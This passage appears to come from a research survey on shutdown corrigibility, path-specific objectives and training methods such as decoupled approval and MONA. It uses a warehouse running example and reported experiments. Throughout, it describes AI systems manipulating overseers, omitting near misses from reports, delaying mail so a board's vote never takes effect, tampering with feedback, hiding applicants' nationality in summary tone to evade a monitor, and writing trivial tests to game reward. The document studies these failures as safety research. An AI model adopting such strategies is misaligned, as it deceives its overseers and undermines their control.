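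The second view seems right. The AI does not influence the coin, so using it as evidence creates no incentive to interfere. The path-specific procedure of Farquhar and colleagues separates evidence from influence. It reuses the same noise terms in both of its runs, so the coin lands the same way in each, and the third plan gets its full 2.5.

Taylor found more serious consequences in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She imagines a hidden mechanism that very rarely jams the button and equally rarely presses it. The AI is scored only in these two cases, on the normal task when the button jams and on the shutdown task when the mechanism presses it. Pushing or guarding the button has no effect in these cases, so the AI has no reason to do it. But the AI plans for a world in which the button is unrelated to what people want.

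Such an AI makes bad bets. Carey's 2018 post *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* describes a person who has a finger on the shutdown button and is 99 per cent likely to press it. Someone offers the AI a coupon worth $1 if the button is not pressed. An AI that gives equal weight to a press and no press will pay up to 50 cents for the coupon, which is worth about one cent.

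Taylor's second problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, is that the AI has a reason to talk people out of stopping it by means other than the button. If the button jams, those who tried to press it will turn to other means, such as bombs, and the AI cares about its normal task in exactly those worlds. In the warehouse, a system with no reason to influence the stop instruction could still gain by persuading the board never to cut the power.

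Carey proposes protecting human behaviour and the button state together, by having the AI weigh each combination of the two by its probability under some fixed policy. The AI would then treat a finger on the button as evidence about the button's state, value the coupon at a cent, and barely prepare for the case where the button jams. The danger is that an AI that wrongly became sure nobody would press the button would stop preparing to obey, and people have a shutdown button precisely because the AI might be wrong. An AI following the path-specific procedure has the same weakness, because it prepares only for instructions that occur in its simulation of the default.

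Carey's remedy is to give the case where people press the shutdown button a minimum weight, whatever the AI believes. The AI would still make some bad bets, because it would always prepare a little too much for a shutdown. That hardly matters if shutting down takes few resources, but Carey sees no way to keep the minimum weight and avoid bad bets entirely.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The proposals so far concern what the system has a reason to do. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked instead what its behaviour would have to be like for people to be in control. In their model the system acts, a human says "stop" or "continue", the system acts again, and then it and anything it has built either shut down or keep running. They treat the shutdown as a separate event from the system's decision to shut down, because a system may decide to stop after building machines that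 won't. They then define three properties:

- **Obedience**: if someone intervenes to make the instruction "stop", the system and everything it has built shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance**: the human says "stop" whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be worse off if the system continues than if it shuts down.
- **Caution**: shutting the system down would not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

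Vigilance is a property of the human, but the system can destroy it by deceiving them or withholding information. Caution is needed because a system could otherwise make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed human would never dare to stop it. Carey and Everitt call a system with all three properties *shutdown instructable* and prove that it leaves the human, in expectation, no worse off than the neutral level. The definition still permits some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they gained overall.

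### Planning for both instructions

Carey and Everitt use these definitions to compare utility indifference with *causal indifference*, which they attribute to Taylor's second post. Causal indifference selects the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(continue)] + E[U_S | do(stop)]

where U_S is −k if anything keeps running after a stop and 0 otherwise. Both instructions count, with weights that the system cannot change, so it has no reason to influence which one it receives. Carey and Everitt class this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the system's first action to the instruction.

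With the conveyor belts, the obedient software scores 9.9 + 0 and the other software scores 10 − k, so the system chooses belts that stop whenever k is above 0.1. Nothing offsets the deduction, so the system prepares for a stop even if it is sure none will come. The news-managing arm fails too, because do(continue) leaves the coin fair.

Their Propositions 16 and 17 state when each method gives a shutdown instructable system, if k is large enough:

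| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first action that is best for the task, given "continue", must leave the human vigilant | Every optimal policy must leave the human vigilant once k is large |
| Ability to stop | Every such first action must leave some way to stop | At least one obedient policy must exist |
| Caution | Shutting down must be harmless under every policy | Every optimal policy must be cautious once k is large |
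| Chance of each instruction | Must be above zero under every policy | No requirement |
| Result | The system obeys the stop instructions that actually occur | The system would obey any stop instruction |

The second row explains the difference with the belts. Utility indifference can produce an obedient system only if nothing the system might do to carry out its task could make it unstoppable. Causal indifference requires only that the system have at least one way to remain stoppable, because the deduction will lead the system to take it.

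To see why obedience follows in Proposition 17, suppose the expected task score always lies between −η and η. A policy that fails to stop with probability p scores at most η − kp. An obedient policy scores at least −η, so the disobedient policy scores lower if k is larger than 2η/p. The model contains finitely many policies, so one value of k is large enough to rule out all the disobedient ones.

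Obeying instructions that would never normally occur matters because people change their minds. Carey and Everitt proved that a system is obedient and its human is vigilant if and only if the system would still leave that human at least as well off as shutting down would if their wishes changed, provided the change did not make them less vigilant.

### A human who is not told enough

Both propositions assume vigilance, and neither method gives the system any reason to make that assumption true. Suppose a report that lists every near miss takes 0.1 units more to prepare than one that leaves them out. The full report would help the board decide whether to stop the fleet, but causal indifference has already fixed both instructions and their weights. The full report scores 9.9 and the short one 10, so the system sends the short one. It omits the near misses to save time, not to keep the fleet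 running, and would omit good news just as readily if that saved time.

Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in an appendix in which the system manipulates the human. The human wants the system to shut down half the time and, if left alone, says "stop" exactly when they want this. If the system manipulates them first, they may fail to say "stop" when they should. Manipulation also raises the task score when the instruction is "continue". Under utility indifference, the system plans for "continue", so it manipulates the human and then obeys whatever they say. Causal indifference selects the same policy, which earns the highest possible score with both instructions held fixed. When the manipulated human wrongly lets the system continue, the result is worth −4 to them. Their average outcome is −1/4, so they would have done better to shut the system down.

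The system always obeys and gains nothing from the change in the instruction. It manipulates the human for a small, unrelated benefit, like the warehouse system that slants a report to save time.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm avoids this by treating obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints and maximising the task score among the policies that satisfy all three. It works by definition if any such policy exists. But vigilance and caution refer to what is really good for the human, and Carey and Everitt concede that if designers could specify this, they could have the system maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or using impact measures to keep a shutdown harmless. They expect some of these to fall short because the proofs require vigilance with probability 1.

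Hudson's more recent method also relies on something else to keep the human informed. It first lets the system refuse any correction without penalty, so the system has no use for ways of avoiding correction that would set back its goal. It then scores each action as if the system had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. Going straight to the target while refusing requests has the highest value under the original goal. The new score gives that same value, plus the bonus, to going straight there and accepting requests, so the agent has no reason to detour to the button. Hudson reports that the method worked in grid worlds and, when applied through prompts alone, made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning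 from a monitor that could shut them down.

Hudson relies on the original goal, which the method transforms, to keep the human informed and make shutdown harmless. The method therefore depends again on the reward that the warehouse's designers could not write.

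## How overseers can still be influenced when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective changes only a system's reasons for acting, so a system that leaves near misses out of its report to save time can still mislead the board.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes such cases by design. Everitt and colleagues note that all of an agent's optimal policies may affect a variable in the same way without the agent having such an incentive, if the variable does not affect the agent's utility. Carey therefore defines a broader *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent or is a side effect. In the version of the warehouse example where slanting the report saves time, the path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive on the board but leaves an impact incentive.

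### The side-effect condition

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also draw a comparison with computer security. A website that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives are meant for states that, like those files, are protected against accidents but not against deliberate attack.

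The puzzle box makes the condition look easier to meet than it is, because an optimising system does not act at random. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible reports would mislead the board. A system that picked reports at random would mislead it 1 per cent of the time. But if the misleading reports are also the quickest to write, because they leave the most out, a system that optimises for speed will send one every month. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the content that most interests a user, given their present views, would also radicalize them. They call this an incentivized side effect and leave it for future work.

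One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad outcome can show that a state is not robust. Proving that a state is robust seems much harder, and Farquhar and colleagues regard it as an open problem. Anything an agent can manipulate is, by definition, not robust to every possible behaviour, so its robustness is a matter of degree and depends on what the agent is likely to do. They think it may be reasonable to claim robustness for things that engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. A safety board might fall into the second group if it also hears from unions and insurers, but probably not if it learns about the fleet only from the system's monthly report.

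### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested how much influence remains in a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the program draws 10 users, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. A user clicks with a probability that depends on their current interest in that type, and the network receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so the program draws their type more often. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever the network shows them.

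Farquhar and colleagues treat users' interests as the delicate state, but not users' loyalty, because they consider it fair for a recommender to win people over by serving them well.

Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, makes the networks' recommendations more accurate. Every ten steps, the program also compares a population of networks and copies the best over the worst. Copying can favour manipulation, because a network whose users have developed predictable tastes gets a good score. The path-specific versions therefore calculate the score used for copying as if the users had the interests given by one of the three baselines described earlier.

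The experiment also included *context swapping*, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed. It moves each network to a different group of users at every step, so when one network changes its users' tastes, another network usually gets the benefit. The networks return to the same groups after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it. For comparison, another recommender chose articles at random. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs with different random seeds.

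All three baselines reduced the drift, and the recommendations were about as accurate as under ordinary training. Loyalty changed at roughly the same rate under every method, as expected if the objective protects only what the designers marked as delicate. Under context swapping, drift was low at first only because the constant change of users slowed the networks' learning. The variety of users later made the networks more accurate, and the drift increased.

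In this simulation, people grow fonder of whatever they see, so a more accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing them their favourite topics. The path-specific versions did not prevent this, since they still learned to recommend accurately.

Even the random recommender caused some drift. Suppose a user's interest is 28 per cent in football and 8 per cent in each of nine other topics. Every article adds a little weight to its own topic, and the program then rescales the weights so that they total 100 per cent. Showing only football would increase football's share, but picking topics at random moves all ten shares towards 10 per cent, so the user gradually loses their preference for football. The random recommender has no objective, so no change to an objective could have prevented this.

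In this simulation, removing the incentive reduced the influence on users but left a good deal of it. How much would remain with real people is unknown, because Farquhar and colleagues assumed the rule by which users' interests grow. They also could not say how much of the drift was harmful. They could calculate a return corrected for harm in the ice cream game, but not here, because they do not know what a recommender ought to do to people's preferences.

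### When a kept variable stands in for the board

The simulation's program specified how clicks depend on interests, so it could insert the baseline interests and calculate the result. A real system usually has to learn such relationships from data. Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that a learned model can bring back the manipulation. They were criticising an early version of the recommender that takes its reward from a frozen model of the user's preferences.

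In one example, an AI in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and tries to maximise what the players spend. A new player can buy a cheap longsword or an expensive, flashy weapon, and knows at first that the two are equally good. If the AI matches the player against an expert with the flashy weapon, the player loses, attributes the expert's win to the weapon and buys one. The designers try to prevent this by scoring each match according to what the player would have bought if they still ranked the weapons as they did at first.

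The fix works if the flashy weapon is also a sword. The player learns the same fighting skills from either expert, so the two matches differ only in how they affect the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the AI predicts that the player will buy the longsword after either match.

Suppose the flashy weapon is a mace. A player who loses to it comes away overrating maces, but also with some idea of how to use one. The designers have excluded the effect on the ranking but kept the effect on skill. To score this match, the AI has to predict what a player with the original ranking and some skill with a mace would buy, and its data contain no such player.

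| Ranking of weapons | Skill | In the data? | Purchase if the ranking decides | Purchase if the skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sword | Yes | Longsword | Longsword |
| Favours the mace | Mace | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Original | Mace | No | Longsword | Mace |

Both rules fit everything the AI has observed. If it learns the rule based on the ranking, it has no reason to promote the mace, but if it learns the rule based on the skill, it promotes the mace as it did before the fix. The skill is then a *proxy* for the ranking, because it carries the same information.

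The same thing could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the shift supervisors also read the system's report, and in every past month they were relaxed when the board loosened the limit and tense when it did not. A model trained on those months cannot separate the limit's effect on the 6 extra units from the effect of the supervisors' mood. The designers left the supervisors in S, so in the scoring model their mood responds to the candidate report, while the board's limit stays as recorded. If the model attributes a share w of the 6 units to the supervisors, the slanted report scores 9.6 + 3w, which is higher than the plain report's 10.6 when w is above one third.

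The proof that the system has no instrumental control incentive on the board still holds here. But the system does have an incentive to relax the supervisors, and the same report that relaxes them also wins over the board.

More data would help, but perhaps not enough. Armstrong and Gorman expect that an AI with plenty of data could estimate the missing case, but only from very unusual people. They imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist does. They also argue that learned models will tend to favour the actions that scored best before the fix, because those actions are correlated with high spending in the data. One way out is to build the counterfactual on a random future event that carries no information about the present, as Armstrong's early work on indifference did,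 but a safety board's opinions are not such an event.

### The reply, and what Holtman added

The researchers whose design Armstrong and Gorman had criticised agreed, in a reply under the post, that a system with no control incentive on a variable can still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They defended the concept as a description of an agent's instrumental goals, and renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the person on purpose. The researchers accepted that he might be partly right.

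Armstrong seems right about learned models. A system looking for the report that best relaxes the supervisors searches just as hard as one looking for the report that best persuades the board, and it may well find the same report. The general problem is still unsolved. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list a formal understanding of proxies as an important open question in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

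They also describe a common design with an incentive that the single-agent diagram does not show. An *actor* chooses actions, and a separate *critic* scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path from the action to that score runs through the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, which do depend on that state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control it. In the warehouse, a critic trained on real monthly output could learn that output tends to rise after slanted reports. A system trained to maximize that critic's score would slant its reports, although its diagram contains no path through the board.

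The designers therefore have to keep the effects of influence out of the data as well as the diagram. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender could use a model trained to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself. Koen Holtman, in the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives*, found this workable but wasteful, since learning from only one post per user would discard much of the useful data. A person's original opinions are also hard to infer from their clicks. Real recommenders pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate what people thought before seeing the recommendations from what they thought afterwards. A warehouse would have even less data, with one board and perhaps a dozen reviews a year.

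Holtman still saw a benefit in removing the incentive, and illustrated it with a recommender that plans a sequence of five posts. Each post ends with a link to the next, and the user either clicks the link or leaves. Users click a link to a post about cats half the time. They click a first link to a post about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click every panda link after that. The expected numbers of clicks are:

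| Sequence | Predicted from the users' original opinions | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.66 | 2.00 |

An ordinary recommender shows the pandas, while one that scores posts by the users' original opinions shows the cats, because it ignores how the first panda post would change the reader's opinions. Holtman describes this as a kind of myopia that makes the agent invest less in changing opinions than would earn the most clicks.

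Whether removing the incentive helps depends on how often users click. If they clicked the first panda link 55 per cent of the time, the panda sequence would score 1.16 on their original opinions and beat the cats. The recommender would then show pandas to everyone and turn 55 per cent of its users into enthusiasts, even though it had no incentive to change their opinions. Holtman made the related point that if every post available to an agent changes people's minds, the agent will change people's minds whichever post it chooses. The diagram still contains an arrow from the posts to the users' opinions, which Holtman reads as a clear warning.

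### Where the overseers end

The designers can address the problem with the supervisors by moving them into H. That removes one proxy, but there may be others, and each variable moved into H is one fewer that the system can be rewarded for improving. The designers therefore can't move every variable, and whatever they leave out remains open to influence, as the site manager did.

Suppose they define H as the board members' beliefs and their vote. The limit is loose this month, and after a plain report the board will vote for a strict one with probability 0.9. The vote takes effect when a clerk receives the order and enters it into the robots' speed governors. The system's robots also carry the internal mail, and delaying the mail for a month uses up 1 unit. The path-specific score is 10.6 if the mail arrives on time. If the system delays it, the loose limit stays in force and the score is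 16 − 1 = 15, so the system delays the mail. This doesn't change the members' beliefs or their vote, but it keeps the vote from taking effect.

The path-specific objective protects the board's inputs better than its outputs. The designers cut every arrow into H, so the system gains nothing by tampering with the incident files that the board reads. The arrows leading out of H have to stay so that the board's limit governs the robots in the model, but the limit reaches the robots through clerks, mail and software that the system may be able to alter.

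Changes in who sits on the board and who attends pose the same problem as the mail. If H contains the beliefs of five named members, the system can gain by moving the meeting to a day when the strictest of them is away, or by helping a more lenient candidate replace one of them. To protect the board as an institution, the designers would have to include in H who sits on it, who attends, and everything that happens to a decision until it reaches the robots.

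A more detailed world model does not settle which variables count as the overseers. The most ambitious approach that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss uses a model formally verified as an abstraction of the basic laws of physics. Such a model might have no variable for the board, and a report's influence would consist of many small physical effects on paper, light and nerve cells. A path-specific objective can only cut arrows into variables that someone has identified as the overseers, so if nobody has identified any, the system has an ordinary objective. If the designers identify only the members' brains, the system can still gain by altering a video link between a member and the meeting.

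Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to establish safety. A molecule's toxicity, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Similarly, whether a report would mislead a particular board depends on what its members already know and whom they trust.

The designers also need to be able to observe what they put into H. Beliefs are not on record the way limits and votes are, and Farquhar and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their method. When part of the delicate state is hidden, they cut the arrows into both the hidden and visible parts. The agent can then no longer calculate its own score, and the designers can do so only if they know the hidden part.

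Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention an idea from philosophy that some researchers use, which is to draw an agent's boundary around the events it cares to measure and influence. This might help define the board's boundary, since it would include the incident files and the speed governors and exclude the office furniture. But it would also include the robots, whose speed is what the board cares about most. The system has to move the robots to do its job, so the designers would still need to decide which of the board's concerns to protect.

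### What a verifier can check

By following the arrows, a verifier can prove that a diagram contains no path from the system's action through the board to the score. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues holds for every set of functions that fits the diagram, so the proof does not depend on how easily the report sways the board. They point out that some of the arrows follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. In the warehouse, for example, a verifier can check the code, as it would for other software, to establish whether the scoring program ever lets the candidate's run alter the recorded state of the board.

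The verifier cannot prove that the diagram fits the warehouse. If the designers forgot that the robots carry the mail, the proof is still correct but does not protect the board. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for such errors when their probability can be bounded. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property that provably holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance of error each month, the guarantee for two years is about 79 per cent. That result depends on the 1 per cent figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a model of a safety board.

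People may also change in response to the system after the verifier has finished. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, that record is no longer good evidence that the car is safe. A board might similarly read its reports less carefully after a year without an accident. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold, with a backup system that takes over if they do not. A monitor for the warehouse could poll the board regularly and compare its answers with the model's forecast. As with any survey of the board, the results would have to stay out of the system's score.

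Even if the diagram is correct, the absence of a path does not prove that the system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues list the requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world among *conservative* specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. A path-specific objective meets a narrower requirement, that the system have no incentive to influence the board. The example of the slanted report that saves time shows that this is not sufficient.

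The verifier therefore needs a safety specification that covers what happens to the board, and must check it in a model where the board responds. The scoring model is the wrong place to look, because the designers have removed the board's responses from it. For the slanted report that saves 1 unit, the two models give these results:

| | Scoring model | Full world model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 11.6 | 14.6 |
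| Chance of a loose limit | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the report loosened a limit that would have stayed strict | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the specification caps the last of these chances at 0.05. In the scoring model, every report passes because no report can change the recorded limit. The slanted report fails in the full model, even if the noise table is wrong, because every table consistent with the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 puts this chance between 0.5 and 0.6.

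When the probabilities are uncertain, the verifier can check the specification against a set of possible boards, which is how Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human behaviour in general. The set is hard to choose, because no report passes if the set includes boards that might react to any report in any way, but a set limited to boards like those in past data may leave out the real one.

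Designers could use the verifier as a filter, so that the system sends the report with the highest path-specific score among those that pass. This would block the slanted report but also bring back a little of the incentive that the objective removed. Suppose a quick report fails because it would sway the board, but passes when the system adds a second message that sways the board back. If sending both is still quicker than writing a plain report, the system gains from the second message's effect on the board.

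A specification of the report's content avoids this because it does not mention the board's reaction. A verifier could compare each report with the fleet's logs and reject any that leaves out a near miss, without modeling what the board members think. This rule would catch the shortened report, but not one that lists every near miss in an appendix that nobody reads.

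## Training methods that stop rewarding influence on the evaluator

The procedures described so far need a causal model of the overseers that a program can run, and developers of current AI systems rarely have one. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, people or programs rate what it did, and an algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting goal as a formula, so developers can't replace the real board with a recorded one in it. But they control which ratings the algorithm uses and which actions it credits for them. If the rating of an action never reflects what that action did to the rater, training does not reward the system for influencing the rater.

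### Earlier methods

One early method, current-reward-function optimisation, uses past observations to learn a model of the world and a model of the reward, then trains the system entirely inside these models. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that simulated actions cannot directly tamper with the learned reward. This removes the path from the system's actions to whatever computes its score. The method doesn't protect a board that sets limits, because a system that gets more reward under a looser limit would still learn to influence the simulated board.

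Two other proposals apply to systems that learn their goal from people's feedback. Everitt and colleagues proposed counterfactual reward, in which the system learns from the feedback people would have given if it had followed a default policy. This cuts the path from its real behaviour to the feedback. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues defined uninfluenceable reward learning, which treats what people want as a fact that the system can discover but cannot change.

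Decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, uses real ratings. An overseer rates single actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the system tries to get the best rating for its next action. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, the overseer rates the other, and the algorithm learns only from that rating.

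Suppose the warehouse system currently sends plain and slanted reports equally often. An unswayed board would rate a plain report 1 and a slanted one 0, but a board that has just read a slanted report feels generous and adds 3 to whatever it rates next. The average ratings are:

| Report the board rates | Board rates the report it has just read | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
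| Slanted | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

Ordinary training makes slanted reports more common, while decoupled approval makes them rarer. Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering that shifts all ratings by the same amount doesn't change the average update of a standard training algorithm.

Persuasion often won't meet that condition. A persuaded board will probably rate slanted reports specifically more highly. If only those reports get the 3 extra points, their average rating is 3p, where p is the share of slanted reports among those the system sends. Plain reports still average 1, so training favours slanted ones once p is above one third. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that actions which raise their own ratings break the assumption. They suspect the method can still work while such actions are rare, as it does here when p is below one third.

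Experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between paired movable blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
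| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent is presumably accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from rating single actions, and drawing a separate action for the rating reduced tampering further. The ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about human overseers, who make mistakes and can be persuaded.

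The second row supports the earlier worry about penalizing visible slanting. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

### An agent that learns to signal honestly

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on a path-specific objective in two games small enough to have a complete causal graph. In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only this move decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

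Ordinary training teaches the signaller to defend every time, which deceives the opponent whenever the signaller is weak, and its average score is 2.9. For the path-specific version, Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's move to the opponent's decision during training. The signaller's move then affects its score only through the point for a suitable move, so it learns to retreat when weak. In the real game, the opponent attacks when the signaller retreats, and the signaller's average score falls to 2.8.

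In the second game, the signaller sees a number that another player has to guess, and it earns points only through that player's guess. One time in ten, a particular wrong guess earns it more points than the right one. With the arrow removed, the signaller's choices don't affect its score, so it learns nothing. This seriously limits the method, because many AI systems exist to inform people.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception before accepting it. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. The check was reliable because a program could test every possible situation, which would be much harder outside such tiny games. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from.

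### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

A more recent method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), does not use a causal model of the overseers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system follows an unwanted strategy whose early steps set up a high reward later. The slanted report is an example, because writing it uses up a unit of output and the system benefits only when the board loosens the limit.

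Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow:

r(now) + r(next step) + … + r(last step)

MONA credits it with only two quantities:

r(now) + approval(now)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and it must be made without observing the action's results. In the warehouse, ordinary training credits the slanted report with the 3 extra units that the looser limit brings on average. Under MONA, the report's reward is the loss of 1 unit plus whatever the overseer thinks the report will contribute. An overseer who sees no benefit in slanting gives it no extra approval, so the system learns to send the plain report even if the overseer wouldn't recognize a slanted one.

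Farquhar and colleagues (2025) use the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to show which paths MONA removes. At each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, while an agent under ordinary training also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

MONA selects causal paths by time, whereas the path-specific objective of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt selects them by the variables they pass through. The path-specific objective lets a warehouse system plan years ahead as long as it treats the board as fixed. MONA doesn't require anyone to define where the board begins and ends, but it gives the system credit for harmless long-term benefits only if an overseer foresees them.

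### The test environments

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of those tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 others for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

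After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write trivial tests for its own code. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

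In the second environment, the model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

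MONA reached roughly that figure and ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The model under ordinary training had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply, while the score under MONA did not change.

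The evidence suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid this information. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. With accurate approval, a MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the optimisation horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons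 gave good performance without any blocking.

All three environments included a hack by design, and the two with language models had only two steps each. Another environment, an auction between two agents, gave no useful comparison because ordinary training never converged on the collusion that the researchers expected MONA to prevent.

### Why the approval must not depend on results

A developer might want to base the approval on evidence instead of an overseer's guess. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The model could no longer benefit from coordinating with its own later step. But it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

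Like the safety board, the frozen copy reads what the system writes, and its response determines the system's score.

Better forecasters can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, expect a high reward, and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders liked it.

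### What MONA leaves rewarded, and what it costs

Under MONA, an action can still influence its own approval. If the warehouse board approves each report after reading it, and slanting a report raises the approval by 2 points but reduces output by 1 unit, the system has a net gain of 1 from slanting. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) say that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think well of its action. They cite chatbot flattery as a problem MONA cannot solve, because a single flattering answer can immediately earn a high rating.

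They advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate, and combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate it. In the warehouse, the approval could come from an auditor who has the fleet's logs. The system would then gain nothing by swaying the board. It could still gain by swaying the auditor, but the auditor would at least be harder to mislead about near misses.

MONA does not rule out accidental hacking. An action that looks good to the overseer may happen to set up a later hack, which the system may then exploit. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) think this is much less dangerous than a system that searches for hacks.

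The drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move against Lee Sedol, expert players first thought it was a mistake. Under MONA, a move like that would earn little approval, so the program would probably never learn it. MONA can still train an agent that outperforms its overseers. If the approval equals the value an expert could obtain from the resulting position, the agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. This is because at each step it picks the action that would be worth most if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options.

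Farquhar and colleagues (2025) considered the systems of early 2025 too weak to need MONA and recommended it for them only in special cases where developers could not tolerate even rare disguised failures. Models have become much more capable since then, so this advice may no longer hold.

### Training without regard to consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes removing *all* the consequences of a system's answers from its training. The system only predicts how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system treats people's goals and opinions as things to explain and doesn't learn to imitate them.

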